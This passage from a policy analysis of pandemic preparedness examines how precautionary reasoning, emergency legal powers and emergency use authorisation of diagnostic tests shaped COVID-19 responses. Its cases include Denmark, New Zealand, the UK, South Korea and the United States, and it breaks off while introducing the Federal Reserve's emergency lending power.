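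Ministers examined the costs less urgently. The prime minister's office asked the finance ministry for an economic assessment on 27 February and received a full one on 5 April, 25 days after the lockdown and about a month after deciding on the first aid packages. The government had worst-case estimates of L but almost no estimate of C.

The inquiry's own summary, the Danish Parliament's *Managing the Covid-19-Crisis* (2021), criticises both the health authorities and the central government. It credits the health authorities with careful advice, but faults their reliance on experience with influenza. It also faults the forecasts of hospital demand, which were too high and which nobody corrected as better figures came in. Although the central government saw the risk early, it began emergency preparations only when the virus reached Denmark, 37 days after the permanent secretary's first request.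 Her office distrusted the experts' caution, but it did not take even inexpensive steps any sooner.

### Waiting for proof of distancing, masks and airborne spread

Brostrøm's view of borders was close to the orthodox one. WHO's experts had dismissed forced quarantine in 2006, and its 2019 guidelines for pandemic influenza still advised against quarantining people exposed to the virus, because this would be hard to carry out and had no obvious rationale. Birch recounts that in February 2020 the British government's scientific advisers described a complete border closure as "draconian".

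Evidence was lacking partly because no modern government had tried distancing on a national scale, and few would try it without evidence. China did, and then Italy. Neil Ferguson, the Imperial College modeller, later told The Times that British scientists had assumed Europe could not get away with China's measures, until Italy adopted them. Experts had treated the absence of trials almost as evidence that distancing could not be done.

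Advice on masks raised a similar problem, though a mask costs far less than a lockdown. In April 2020 WHO did not recommend masks for healthy people in the community because it considered the evidence insufficient. It changed its advice on 5 June. Waiting for a conclusive trial would have taken much longer. In a Danish trial published that November, 1.8 per cent of the people advised to wear masks caught the virus, against 2.1 per cent of the rest, a difference that could easily have been chance. The trial also did not test whether masks protected other people. For something so cheap, a modest probability of benefit should have been enough. The shortage of surgical masks in hospitals was a good reason not to encourage the public to buy them, but it did not apply to homemade masks.

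WHO's position on how the virus spread was firmer and took longer to change. At a press conference on 11 February, its Director-General said that the virus was airborne, then withdrew the statement, calling "airborne" a "military word". *Orthodoxy, illusio, and playing the scientific game* attributes the phrase to WHO's advisory work on biological weapons, in which officials classify an unknown respiratory pathogen as airborne until firm evidence allows them to reclassify it.

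For COVID-19, WHO instead put the burden of proof on those who said the virus was airborne. On 28 March it announced on Twitter that the disease was "NOT airborne" and called claims to the contrary misinformation, as *What were the historical reasons for the resistance to recognizing airborne transmission* recounts. As a result, health workers were advised to wear N95 respirators, which filter out fine particles, only during procedures such as intubation, according to *How did we get here*.

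That summer 239 scientists from 32 countries asked WHO to revise its advice, and WHO replied that their evidence was unconvincing, as *Communicating scientific uncertainty in a rapidly evolving situation* records. MacIntyre and Ananda-Rajah (2020), in *Scientific evidence supports aerosol transmission of SARS-COV-2*, complain of "shifting goalposts". Sceptics first denied that the virus spread through the air. They asked whether it could infect anyone after researchers found its genetic material there, and whether the dose was large enough after researchers found viable virus. When a body raises its standard of proof each time somebody meets it, that is a sign that it has already made up its mind.

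The advisers' training may be a more innocent explanation. According to *Miasmas, mental models and preventive public health*, most of WHO's expert group were clinicians with a background in hospital infections and evidence-based medicine, and they made little use of evidence about mechanisms, such as how many fine particles people release by speaking. Assuming airborne spread from the start would have increased demand for respirators, which were scarce. But opening windows was nearly free, and WHO did not begin to promote ventilation until November 2020.

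### When precaution delays a remedy

Precaution can cause delay when officials apply it to a remedy. In March 2021 doctors in several European countries reported unusual blood clots in people who had recently received AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine. Denmark suspended the vaccine on 11 March, and Germany, France, Italy and Spain did so on 15 March. Three days later the European Medicines Agency, which assesses medicines for the EU, concluded that the benefits outweighed the risks, and several countries resumed almost at once. The delay was short, but YouGov polls that month found that majorities in France, Germany and Spain considered the vaccine unsafe. The reports of clots would no doubt have alarmed people even without the pauses.

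The suspicion was correct, and in April the agency listed the clots as a very rare side effect. But the balance of risks depended on age. Statisticians at Cambridge University's Winton Centre estimated the vaccine's effects over 16 weeks where few people were infected. Per 100,000 people in their sixties, it would prevent about 14 admissions to intensive care and cause 0.2 cases of serious harm. For people in their twenties, the figures were 0.8 and 1.1. Suspending the vaccine for everyone therefore withheld it from people in their sixties, for whom it would prevent about seventy intensive care admissions for every case of serious harm it caused.

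Denmark gave up the vaccine altogether in April, which delayed vaccinations by some weeks. The delay did less harm there than it would have done in most countries, because Denmark had few infections and other vaccines on order. Still, the health authority that had wanted proof before closing schools now stopped using a vaccine because of a very small risk. Perhaps officials feel more responsible for harm they cause than for harm they fail to prevent, although the calculation counts both equally.

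### Can precaution justify anything?

Critics of the pandemic response make a broader version of this complaint. The ethicist Zeb Jamrozik told The New Atlantis, an American magazine, that people had used the precautionary principle to shut down the world without fully considering the dangers of doing so. Jay Bhattacharya, then a professor of medicine at Stanford, wanted governments to treat the possible harms of a policy as cautiously as the harms of the disease. Denmark's late economic assessment suggests that their criticism had some merit.

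If every option could do grave harm, the precautionary principle can seem to support any of them. Birch cites Sarah Lewis and colleagues, who argued in 2021 that precaution meant keeping schools open, because closing them exposed children to isolation, abuse and lost learning. Even so, Goldner Lang notes in *“Laws of Fear” in the EU* (2021) that one of the principle's fiercest American critics accepted it for COVID-19.

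The usual reply is that a precaution must also be proportionate. A government can take early and sweeping measures that are still proportionate to the danger, so this requirement differs from a proportional strategy. *The Proportionality of Lockdowns* (Möller 2021) describes proportionality as the test that courts in liberal democracies apply to repressive state measures. *Pandemics and the precautionary principle* observes that not everyone includes it in the precautionary principle. Goldner Lang points out that EU courts ask whether a milder measure would have protected health equally well, which nobody can say when the science is uncertain. The check is therefore weakest in the early weeks, when governments are most likely to overreact.

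In Birch's version, a threat justifies precautions only if it is urgent, grave and credible. Credibility requires substantial evidence, but not proof. The precautions must then pass the four tests, applied below to school closures.

- **Permissible in principle.** International law allows governments to suspend the right to education in an emergency, unlike the right to freedom from torture.
- **Adequate.** The whole package of measures must bring the risk down to an acceptable level or, failing that, as low as any permissible option can. British modellers estimated in March 2020 that closing schools would cut the number of people each patient infects by 10 to 20 per cent. If other measures had brought that number to 1.1, closing schools would bring it below 1 and the epidemic would shrink. If they had brought it only to 2, the epidemic would go on growing.
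- **Reasonably necessary.** Governments should close no more of the school system than they need to, which favours partial closures.
- **Consistent.** A precaution should not create a new threat serious enough to warrant undoing it. Birch thinks this would have been a very strong objection to a strategy that Imperial College modelled, with schools closed for two thirds of the time until a vaccine arrived. One or two closures are harder to judge.

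These tests meet the objection that precaution ignores its own harms, because applying them requires counting those harms. They only partly meet the other objection, because they rule out extreme measures but reasonable people could still disagree about closing schools for three months.

Birch would leave that judgement to an assembly of 150 to 300 randomly chosen citizens, advised by experts. The full procedure takes six days, and cases that double every three days would quadruple in that time, so Birch accepts that an assembly might have to finish in one day. It would be easier to hold much of the argument about values before a crisis.

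### Rules of evidence to settle in advance

The most useful rule to settle early is probably the default assumption, which is what officials will believe until somebody shows otherwise. *Science for Pandemic Preparedness* reports that the independent panel that reviewed the pandemic for WHO concluded that WHO should have told countries to assume human-to-human transmission until evidence clearly ruled it out. WHO's practice for biological weapons shows that such a default can also work for airborne spread. Because some defaults are expensive, planners should decide at the same time which measures follow from each one. Assuming airborne spread could require ventilation at once, and respirators for all health workers as soon as stocks allow.

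Institutions can also agree on one standard of proof for cheap, reversible measures and another for costly ones. The same rules could require anyone proposing to suspend a remedy to estimate how much harm each age group would suffer without it.

Advisers and ministers also need a shared vocabulary for probability. Birch recommends attaching fixed ranges of probability to words such as "likely", as British intelligence analysts do, but objects that the analysts' scale describes a 5 per cent chance as "remote". The Danish inquiry recommended standing panels of epidemiologists, economists and lawyers whose advice would be public. Such a panel could have given Danish ministers an estimate of C before April, and would have made it harder for them to attribute their own decision to the health authorities.

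Exact numerical thresholds are harder to fix beforehand. In April 2021 the German parliament passed a law, described in *Proportionality, Evidence and the COVID-19-Jurisprudence in Germany*, that cancelled school attendance in any district where the seven-day total of new infections exceeded 165 per 100,000 people on three consecutive days. Legislators could choose a number because they had a year of data on the disease and a working testing system. In January 2020 nobody could have said what the number should be, and a country with hardly any tests would not have known when it had passed the threshold.

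## Writing emergency powers before the crisis: triggers, holders, limits and review

A government can advise people to stay at home without legal authority, but in most democracies it can order them to do so only under a law that permits it. Parliaments can write such a law years before a crisis. They have to decide what triggers the power, who holds it, what the holder may do and for how long, and who reviews the decisions.

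### Four legal routes

In 2020 governments took four main routes and often combined them.

| Route | Who starts it | How fast | How long | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional state of emergency | Usually the president or cabinet | At once in many countries, but in Latin America often only after the legislature agrees | Usually two to six months, renewable | The legislature usually has to approve it, and courts can often check it |
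| Standing emergency statute | A minister or head of government, once the statute's condition holds | At once | Varies; three months in New Zealand | Courts, and sometimes the legislature |
| Ordinary public health law | A health minister or medical official | Within hours, often with no declaration | As long as the order states | Courts; some legislatures must also confirm orders |
| New COVID-19 act | The legislature | Days to weeks | Usually until a fixed expiry date; two years in the UK | The legislature debates it first, and courts can review its use |

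Harvard Law Review's *States of Emergencies* lists only three routes, because it treats the two kinds of existing statute as one. The two kinds have different triggers, since under one of them a health official can often issue orders without a declared emergency.

About 90 per cent of constitutions provide for a state of emergency, but only a handful expressly mention health, according to *Emergency Law Responses and the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Houlihan and Underwood, 2021). WFD, a British foundation that supports democracy abroad, notes that Ireland's constitution allows one only for war or armed rebellion and that Japan's makes no provision for one because of past abuse. Past abuse also mattered in South Africa, where apartheid governments had misused states of emergency. President Cyril Ramaphosa instead declared a "state of disaster" under an ordinary statute, with much the same effect.

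Public health laws are quick to use but often old. Nepal relied on a 1964 act and Cyprus on a 1932 quarantine law. Such laws may give too little power for a national lockdown, or far more than a democracy would now grant. Legislators can tailor a new act to the crisis, but they have to write it in a hurry.

Whether a government formally declared an emergency is a poor guide to how fast it acted. In Lex-Atlas: Covid-19's *Emergency Powers Dataset* (2023), compiled from reports by legal scholars, 19 of 47 jurisdictions declared an emergency under a statute, five under the constitution and nine under both. The other 14 declared none. They include Taiwan and Singapore, which acted in January 2020, and the UK, which did not.

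### Does an emergency need an unchecked executive?

A long tradition in legal theory holds that only the executive has the information and decisiveness to handle an emergency, so courts and legislatures should stand aside. Its best-known advocate is the German jurist Carl Schmitt, who later defended Hitler's emergency measures. Ginsburg and Versteeg (2020), in *The Bound Executive*, tested the idea by surveying more than a hundred countries. They recorded the legal basis of each country's pandemic response, whether courts or the legislature had overseen it, and whether regional or local governments had pushed back.

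Governments in a slight majority of the 106 countries cited ordinary legislation, although most could have declared a constitutional emergency. Legislatures were involved in 52 per cent of the countries, courts in 41 per cent and regional or local governments in 34 per cent. At least one of the three acted as a check in 82 per cent.

Ginsburg and Versteeg's *COVID-19 and the Bound Executive* describes how courts made governments follow the correct procedure, weighed restrictions against rights, supervised the postponement of elections and sometimes ordered governments to do more. Kosovo's constitutional court struck down limits on movement that the government had imposed by decree without an act of parliament. In Brazil, where President Jair Bolsonaro played down the virus, some courts ordered lockdowns, and a ruling preserved the power of governors and mayors to impose their own restrictions.

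These findings are strong evidence that law can bind a government in an emergency, but weaker evidence about speed, which the survey did not measure. A court that reviews a lockdown months later constrains the government without slowing its response. The count also includes formal oversight in authoritarian states, where courts and legislatures may not be independent. The Brazilian case bears more directly on speed, because it shows that dividing power can make a response faster when the national leader is stalling.

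Ginsburg and Versteeg accept that a war or an invasion may differ from a pandemic, in which information is scattered across the country, local governments carry out most of the measures, and the threat develops slowly enough for the executive to consult others. A contributor to the IACL-AIDC Blog's *Thinking About Executive Power Post-Pandemic* more cautiously concludes that a robust executive has its own constitutional value, which nobody should take for granted. The two positions are compatible if the executive may act first but must answer for it soon afterwards.

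### New Zealand: a power nobody had used

New Zealand had written its emergency powers before COVID-19. The Epidemic Preparedness Act 2006 lets the prime minister issue an "epidemic notice" when an outbreak is likely to significantly disrupt essential government and business activity. The Director-General of Health must recommend the notice, and the health minister must agree to it. The notice lapses after at most three months unless the prime minister renews it.

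While a notice is in force, health officials can use special powers under section 70 of the Health Act 1956 to close premises, ban gatherings and make people isolate. The same powers become available if the government declares a civil defence emergency or the health minister authorises their use, so the minister alone could have made them available on any day in February or March 2020.

On 23 March the prime minister, Jacinda Ardern, announced that New Zealanders would have to stay at home, and the lockdown began two days later. But the Director-General's first order only closed non-essential businesses and banned gatherings without distancing. No order required people to stay at home until 3 April.

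Andrew Borrowdale, a lawyer, challenged the lockdown in court. In *Andrew Borrowdale v Director-General of Health and Attorney-General* (2020), the High Court of New Zealand declared in August that the stay-at-home requirement had been unlawful for its first nine days, although it was necessary, reasonable and proportionate. The government had the power to impose it but had not used that power. The court rejected all his other arguments, including that section 70 could not cover a whole country. The Court of Appeal also upheld the orders, according to Shortland Chambers' *Member Leo Farmer represents appellant in Borrowdale v Director-General of Health* (2021).

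The omission caused no delay, because people obeyed the announcements anyway. Compliance would have been less certain where the public trusted the government less. Ministers also could not have known in March how the courts would interpret a 1956 statute. In May Parliament passed a dedicated COVID-19 act under urgency, a procedure that cuts short the usual scrutiny.

While Parliament was adjourned, a committee chaired by the leader of the opposition questioned ministers in public. Hayward concludes in *Government Authority and the Covid-19 Lockdown* that the cabinet exercised appropriate authority and made no permanent constitutional change.

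New Zealand's Royal Commission on COVID-19 Lessons Learned still called for a standing act on lockdowns, border closures, quarantine and vaccine requirements. Its second report, published in March 2026, recommended that the act receive full parliamentary scrutiny before the next pandemic. The commission's *Whītiki Aotearoa* (2026) argues that such preparation is more likely to succeed in settled times than in a rush.

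The government replied on 29 July. 1News' *Govt accepts most Covid inquiry recommendations* (2026) reports that it accepted 21 of the inquiry's 63 recommendations in full, 36 "in principle" and six in part. The government refused to write a separate pandemic act and promised to review the Health Act instead. It also replaced the "comprehensive plans" that the commission wanted for lockdowns and borders with "flexible, principle-based frameworks".

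A revised Health Act could work as well as a separate act if it states clearly who may do what. Vaguer frameworks are more worrying because they leave officials to make the main choices during the crisis, although their flexibility is useful when the next disease is unlike the last.

### The United Kingdom: why ministers passed over the emergency statute

Britain's general emergency law, the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, lets ministers make regulations within hours that are almost as far-reaching as an act of Parliament, but it also gives Parliament unusually tight control over them. The regulations lapse within seven days of reaching Parliament unless both Houses approve them, Parliament can amend them, and they expire after 30 days even if approved. Ministers may use the act only where existing law might be inadequate or relying on it would risk serious delay.

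The government argued that COVID-19 did not meet this last condition. It had known about the virus for weeks, already had a public health statute and had time to pass another act. Critics suspected that ministers also preferred to avoid the tighter scrutiny, and both explanations may be true. The trigger suits a sudden disaster better than a creeping crisis. A creeping crisis nearly always leaves time to pass a law, but ministers may not recognise the danger until that time has run out.

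British ministers turned first to the Public Health (Control of Disease) Act 1984, which Parliament had updated in 2008. It lets ministers make regulations against infection in England and Wales. In urgent cases they can sign the regulations first and seek Parliament's approval within 28 days, not counting longer recesses. The health secretary used the act on 10 February 2020 to let officials isolate people who might be infected. On 26 March he used it to impose the English lockdown, three days after the prime minister had announced it. The House of Commons did not debate those regulations until 4 May.

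The Coronavirus Act 2020 dealt with most of the rest, from registering retired nurses to holding court hearings by video. Ministers introduced it on 19 March and it became law on 25 March. It also gave ministers in Scotland and Northern Ireland the power to impose a lockdown, because the relevant part of the 1984 act did not apply there. The Commons voted every six months on whether to keep the act's temporary provisions, most of which expired after two years.

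Observers cited by Houlihan and Underwood thought that a national lockdown might have exceeded the scope of the 1984 act. Simon Dolan, a businessman, made this argument in court, claiming that Parliament had meant the act for infected people and particular places. The Court of Appeal rejected it in December 2020, more than eight months after the lockdown began.

### Did powers written in advance make governments fast?

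There are few clear examples from the spring of 2020 of governments that were ready to act but had to wait for legal authority. This suggests that missing authority was not the main cause of delay.

The Solomon Islands government could not shut the border under ordinary law, so it had to declare a constitutional emergency, which it did before the country had any cases. The gap in the law led to a more drastic legal step but apparently caused little delay. Scotland and Northern Ireland lacked lockdown powers until 25 March, but by then the whole UK had been following the prime minister's lockdown announcement for two days.

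Other governments quickly created the authority they needed. Italy's constitution lets the government issue a decree that takes effect at once and lapses unless parliament ratifies it within 60 days. The government issued one on 23 February, two days after doctors found the outbreak in Lombardy, and sealed off eleven towns. France began its lockdown on 17 March under existing health law and a legal doctrine of exceptional circumstances, and parliament passed a new emergency law six days later.

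More often, governments had legal authority and did not use it. The UK's 1984 act could have supported restrictions in England throughout February. By the dates given earlier, 54 days passed between the country's first infection and the announcement of the lockdown, and the law seems to explain almost none of that delay. The regulations appeared three days after the announcement, when most people were already staying at home. Italy declared a national emergency on 31 January, but this mainly released money and eased logistics, and the national lockdown came more than five weeks later.

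Sweden belongs in both groups. Its constitution has no peacetime state of emergency, and its disease law dealt mainly with individuals. In April 2020 parliament gave the government temporary power to close places such as shopping centres and gyms. The government never used this power, which expired on 30 June. When infections rose again in the autumn, ministers wanted new powers but had to wait until a pandemic act took effect on 10 January 2021. It is uncertain how much sooner they would have acted if they had still held the earlier power, since they had shown little wish to use it in the spring.

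The best evidence for writing emergency powers in advance comes from East Asia. South Korea had written suitable laws after SARS and MERS, so it did not need to declare a constitutional emergency, and Taiwan's statute let the health ministry open its command centre before the first local case. Both countries also had recent experience of epidemics, trained staff and better testing, so it is hard to separate the effect of the laws from the effects of these other advantages.

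Existing emergency powers seem to have been helpful but seldom decisive in early 2020. They would matter more in a faster crisis. The Coronavirus Act took six days to pass, which is very quick for a major law, but cases that double every three days quadruple in that time. British ministers could wait for it only because an older statute already allowed them to impose the lockdown.

### The case that emergency powers invite abuse

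Governments may also take emergency powers because they want more power. *This time is different?*, a statistical study of the first wave, found that the main predictor of whether a government declared a state of emergency was how much discretionary power it would gain, and that the severity of the epidemic made no difference. Many governments also issued executive decrees instead of declaring an emergency, and those that did declare one appeared likely to misuse it against journalists.

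The finding about severity is less damning than it looks. A government that declares an emergency before its first case, as the Solomon Islands did, may be acting on precaution, but its declaration will appear unprovoked in a study that tests for a link with cases or deaths. Governments also have little reason to declare an emergency that gives them no useful powers, so conscientious governments might produce the link with discretionary power as well as self-interested ones.

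Hungary's emergency measures are harder to excuse. On 30 March 2020 its parliament let Viktor Orbán's government rule by decree with no end date, although existing laws already gave the government ample power to fight a pandemic. Parliament repealed the measure in June, but on the same day passed another that let the government regain much the same powers. The government had also kept renewing a "state of migration emergency" from 2015, years after the number of refugees had fallen.

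A survey of 142 states by the V-Dem Institute, a Swedish research centre on democracy, put 48 at high risk of democratic decline during the pandemic and another 34 at medium risk (cited in Daly 2020, *Democracy and the Global Emergency*). These were forecasts from the first months. Lex-Atlas found that six of the 48 countries it coded suspended constitutional rights in law or in practice, and that people could challenge health measures in court in all but six.

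Houlihan and Underwood write that most of the clear abuse happened where democracy was already weak or in decline. They add that even good laws do little to restrain a government willing to flout them, and that strong institutions may limit the lasting damage from bad laws. Governments can also avoid declaring an emergency for political advantage. Poland's government relied on ordinary law in 2020, when a state of emergency would have forced it to postpone a presidential election it wanted to hold.

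Even lawful use of emergency powers can provoke a reaction that leaves the next government with less power. All fifty American governors used sweeping emergency powers, and many state legislatures later took some of them away. Schwab (2026), in *Gubernatorial Emergency Powers*, calls this a shortsighted overcorrection. Postell describes how the highest courts of Michigan and Wisconsin had already struck down emergency orders, partly because legislatures had delegated too much power. Clearer limits from the start might have preserved more of the governors' authority.

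### Safeguards that do not slow the first step

How much a safeguard slows a government down depends largely on when it applies. Requiring the legislature to agree beforehand is the strongest check and the slowest. Spain's government avoided it in March 2020 by declaring a "state of alarm", which it could do alone for 15 days. In 2021 the constitutional court ruled, by six votes to five, that such a strict lockdown had required a "state of exception", which parliament must authorise first. A government in a hurry will probably use a legally doubtful power if the constitution makes the lawful one much slower.

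Requiring approval soon after a declaration avoids this problem. Fiji's parliament must approve a declaration within 24 hours. In South Africa, an absolute majority can approve a state of emergency, but any further extension needs three fifths, so the government must win over more of its opponents to prolong the emergency.

An expiry date also limits emergency powers without restricting their first use. In the Lex-Atlas data, the limits on declarations ranged from 15 days in Portugal to six months in Finland, while Brazil tied its declaration to the WHO's. But renewal can become routine. France's health emergency legislation was in force for most of 861 days, longer than Hungary's 673-day emergency, even though French courts and opposition parties were in a much better position to object.

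Sweden's experience also suggests that an emergency power should remain in law, while each use of it should expire quickly. In New Zealand, an epidemic notice lapses after three months, but the 2006 act that allows it stays in force. If the act itself is temporary, the power ends with it, and parliament may have to pass a new act in the next wave.

Publishing the advice behind a decision takes little time. New Zealand's government has promised to release the advice on any major decision affecting individual rights within five working days, according to the National Party's *Government responds to COVID-19 Inquiry* (2026). The same statement describes a dispute that prompt publication would have settled at the time. The Royal Commission found that former ministers never received fuller advice on vaccine mandates for young people, but the health ministry has since said that they received it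 in early 2022. The government has kept the right to withhold legally privileged advice, however, and legal advice would have been the most useful part to publish in the Borrowdale case.

Court review usually comes too late to help people during the first weeks. The Borrowdale judgment came nearly five months after the lockdown began. Lawyers can find many of the same faults earlier by rehearsing. Having officials draft a national stay-at-home order under section 70 as an exercise would probably have exposed the missing order, and it would have forced someone to ask whether the section covered the whole country. A framework is weak if nobody can name who would sign the first order, if its trigger assumes a sudden event, or if ministers already expect to announce a measure first and find the legal basis later.

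## Agencies that already held emergency powers: diagnostic tests in South Korea and the United States, and central bank lending

South Korea and the United States both confirmed their first COVID-19 case on 20 January 2020, and regulators in both countries authorised a first test on 4 February. Three days later, 47 South Korean hospitals and other medical institutions had started testing patients, in addition to government laboratories. On 21 February, only seven American public health laboratories were using the authorised test. The two regulators had nearly the same legal power, so the gap must come from how each country had designed that power and what else each had prepared.

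### How emergency use authorisation works

A regulator normally approves a medical product only after its maker has shown that it is safe and works. Emergency use authorisation lets the regulator permit an unapproved product on weaker evidence while an emergency lasts.

The American version dates from 2004 and has two steps. First, the health secretary determines that there is a serious enough emergency and declares that it justifies authorising a class of products, such as tests. This declaration allows the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to judge each product. HHS Office of Inspector General's *FDA Repeatedly Adapted Emergency Use Authorization Policies* (2022), a review by the health department's internal watchdog, sets out the four conditions for authorisation. The disease must be serious or life-threatening, and there must be no adequate approved alternative. It must be reasonable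 to believe that the product may be effective, and that its known and potential benefits outweigh its risks. Ordinary approval requires "reasonable assurance" of safety and effectiveness, which is a much higher standard of evidence.

South Korea set up a similar power after its 2015 MERS outbreak. The country's disease control agency evaluates a test and asks the drug safety ministry to authorise it. According to FDAnews, the FDA's comparison of the two systems found that Korean regulators were stricter in some ways. They inspected manufacturers' quality systems and ran their own performance tests, while the FDA did not inspect those systems and accepted the manufacturers' data.

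### South Korea: a route built after MERS

In 2015 a single traveller brought MERS to South Korea, where it infected 186 people and killed 38. At first the disease control agency did all the testing itself, but within weeks it had to bring in regional public laboratories, then five commercial laboratories and 40 hospitals. No MERS test had regulatory approval, so the hospitals used products sold for research only, and officials lost time working out which were accurate (Park, Kim and Lee, *Optimal Timing for Expanding Diagnostic Laboratories, South Korea*, 2025).

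The government was harshly criticised for its slow response and went on to make 48 reforms, according to the research programme Exemplars in Global Health. One of them was emergency use authorisation. *Steering the Private Sector in COVID-19 Diagnostic Test Kit Development* (Lee, 2020) describes others. A revised law gave the agency more authority over private companies and regional governments, and the budget for infectious diseases rose from $58 million to $135 million in 2016. About half of that went to research and development, including work on test kits. The agency also began accrediting laboratories.

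It first used the new power in 2016, for the Zika virus. Private laboratories began testing about 60 days after the decision to involve them, compared with ten days in 2020.

After the second COVID-19 case, on 24 January, the agency passed its own test to regional public laboratories, which together could test up to 2,000 people a day. On 27 January, when there were only four known cases, officials called representatives of more than 20 companies back from their Lunar New Year holidays for a meeting at Seoul's railway station. The officials asked for a test and promised swift approval, according to *How South Korea trounced US in race to test people for coronavirus* (2020), a Reuters investigation carried by Dawn. The agency invited applications the next day and published its own testing method the day after, so the companies knew what they had to match.

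While the companies worked on their kits, the agency and a laboratory medicine society trained hospital staff and checked their proficiency, so hospitals were nearly ready when the ministry authorised the first kit, from Kogene Biotech, on 4 February. Hospitals began testing on 7 February, and national capacity rose to about 20,000 tests a day.

The agency soon needed it. On 18 February it confirmed a case linked to a church in Daegu, and two days later it began testing about 9,000 church members. At 2,000 tests a day, testing them all would have taken more than four days, even if nobody else in the country had needed a test.

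South Korea authorised tests quickly without being lax. By late May, 64 products had been submitted for authorisation and six had received it, according to the Ministry of Food and Drug Safety's *K-Quarantine Testing Reagents in the Post-Corona Era* (2020). The FDA had authorised 117 by the end of that month. Park and colleagues work for the disease control agency and have reason to present it well, but the ministry's list confirms the date of the first authorisation. They also admit that South Korea was somewhat lucky, because the COVID-19 test relied on the same technique as the Zika test and the country had companies that could make it. They expect a country that depends on imports or faces a wholly unfamiliar pathogen to take considerably longer.

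### The United States: one authorised test, and it failed

The American health secretary declared a general public health emergency on 31 January and issued a second declaration on 4 February that allowed emergency authorisation of tests. The FDA authorised a test kit from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) that same day, one day after receiving the complete application. Relying on the CDC was normal, because it is often the first American body to obtain samples of a new pathogen.

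The CDC sent its test kit to 115 laboratories. By 10 February, ten public health laboratories had reported that one component did not work properly, and two days later 26 had. The CDC had included this component to detect SARS-like viruses in general, in case the new virus mutated. The test turned out to work without it, and on 26 February the FDA let laboratories leave it out, after the problem had held them up for over two weeks.

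Official reviews differ slightly on why the CDC's first test kits failed. An official the FDA sent to the CDC's laboratories concluded that the test's design was sound and that contamination during manufacturing was to blame. HHS Office of Inspector General's *CDC's Internal Control Weaknesses Led to Its Initial COVID-19 Test Kit Failure* (2023) reports that the CDC's own analysis could not determine the cause and that contamination could not be ruled out. One CDC laboratory had made both the test's reagents and the artificial viral material for checking them, two jobs usually kept separate because traces of the viral material can spoil the reagents. The laboratory in charge had a permanent staff of two or three scientists and no written procedures for developing a kit, and it shipped the kits before finishing its quality checks. KQED's *CDC Report*, an NPR story, adds that CDC officials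 knew of a high failure rate and sent the kits out anyway.

The country need not have lost most of February to a faulty kit, since other laboratories could have used their own tests. But the FDA did not realise how few laboratories were testing. It dealt with test developers rather than the laboratories using the tests, and it assumed dozens were testing. It learned otherwise partly from the news. When it asked the CDC on 21 February, the CDC said seven laboratories were testing and assured it that these and the CDC's own laboratory in Atlanta were meeting the nation's needs. The CDC was also restricting testing mainly to people who had travelled to affected areas or met a known patient, which kept the apparent need low.

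### One declaration, two opposite effects

Large American laboratories often develop tests for their own use. The FDA has long claimed authority over these tests, but in normal times it mostly chose not to enforce its rules, so a hospital could generally use its own test without FDA review. In an emergency the FDA did enforce them, because a wrong result for an infectious disease endangers other people as well as the patient. The Congressional Research Service's *Early Development and Regulation of Diagnostic Testing for COVID-19* (2021) explains that emergency authorisation therefore added a requirement for laboratories using their own tests, even though it let companies sell test kits without full review.

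| Who wants to test | Without an emergency declaration | Once emergency authorisation applies | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| American kit maker | Needs full FDA review | Needs emergency authorisation, on less evidence | Opens a route |
| American laboratory with its own test | Generally needs no FDA review | Needs emergency authorisation | Adds a step |
| South Korean kit maker | Needs full approval | Needs emergency authorisation, on less evidence | Opens a route |
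| South Korean private hospital | Needs an approved product, and none exists for a new disease | May use an authorised kit after training | Opens a route |

In the Reuters investigation, Amesh Adalja of Johns Hopkins University called the American result paradoxical. Reuters blamed the 31 January declaration, but the inspector general's dates show that the 4 February declaration brought emergency authorisation into use.

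On 24 February the Association of Public Health Laboratories asked the FDA to let its members use their own tests. The FDA replied two days later that it would approve outside tests quickly if they met its requirements. On 29 February it relented and let laboratories certified for complex work start testing once they had validated their test and notified the FDA. They then had 15 business days to apply for authorisation. That day the FDA also authorised a test from New York State, the first since the CDC's. According to Fortune (2020), 31 public health laboratories could test by that evening, up from 12 the week before. But most of this increase presumably came from the permission to run the CDC's test without its faulty component.

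The change needed no new law. The FDA only had to return, with conditions, to its usual restraint in enforcing its rules, so it could in principle have issued the same policy on 4 February. The requirement lasted 25 days, long enough for cases that double every three days to grow about 300-fold.

The requirement was not the only cause of those 25 days. Many laboratories did not know that they could apply for authorisation. Others could not have met the conditions, because validating a test required patient samples, which few laboratories could get before mid-March. In the inspector general's survey, 173 of the 226 developers who said they had looked for validation material found it at least somewhat challenging to obtain. On 29 February the FDA also eased the validation conditions, accepting fewer patient samples and more artificial ones. Even then, only seven laboratories notified the agency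 in the first week. The total reached 65 by late March and 245 by 11 May. By 17 March the United States had run about 60,000 tests and South Korea more than 290,000, or roughly thirty times as many per person.

### What the extra step was for

The FDA had a serious reason to want to review laboratories' tests. Its commissioner, Stephen Hahn, told Reuters that wildly inaccurate results would be worse than no tests. Events after the FDA relaxed the rule partly support his concern. Of the first seven laboratories to use the new policy, one withdrew its test because of contamination and three had problems with design or validation. The FDA later examined 125 applications from laboratories and found such problems in 82.

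The FDA had worse results with antibody tests, which show whether someone has been infected in the past. From 16 March it let developers sell them without authorisation. More than 150 were on the market by the end of April, some with false claims that they could diagnose a current infection. In May the FDA began requiring commercial manufacturers to apply for authorisation, and by November it had removed 167 tests from its list of those allowed on the market. FDA officials later called the March policy flawed.

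Still, the FDA's review did not catch the fault that mattered most in February, which was in the CDC's test kit. The FDA had checked evidence about the kit's design and performance, but the fault apparently arose in manufacturing, which the FDA did not inspect. The review requirement kept other tests out without ensuring that the authorised one worked. South Korea's government compared hospitals' early results with its own, so it could find bad tests after they were in use. That seems a better trade-off between speed and accuracy than either extreme the FDA tried.

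Removing a step may also have little effect if other rules still depend on it. On 16 March the FDA let commercial makers of diagnostic tests start selling them before authorisation, but few did. One company told the inspector general that insurers would not pay for an unauthorised test, and certain protections against lawsuits applied only to authorised ones.

### The Federal Reserve: reused designs and a Treasury veto

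The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, also had an emergency power from earlier crises. Section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act, which dates from 1932, lets it lend beyond the banking system in "unusual and exigent circumstances". At least five members of its board must normally agree, and in March 2020 the board had exactly five. The Fed used the section widely in the 2008 financial crisis, including to rescue individual firms. In response, Congress restricted it in 2010 to programmes open to a broad class of borrowers and required the Treasury secretary's prior approval. Like the FDA's requirement for laboratories, this approval adds a step to the use of an emergency power.

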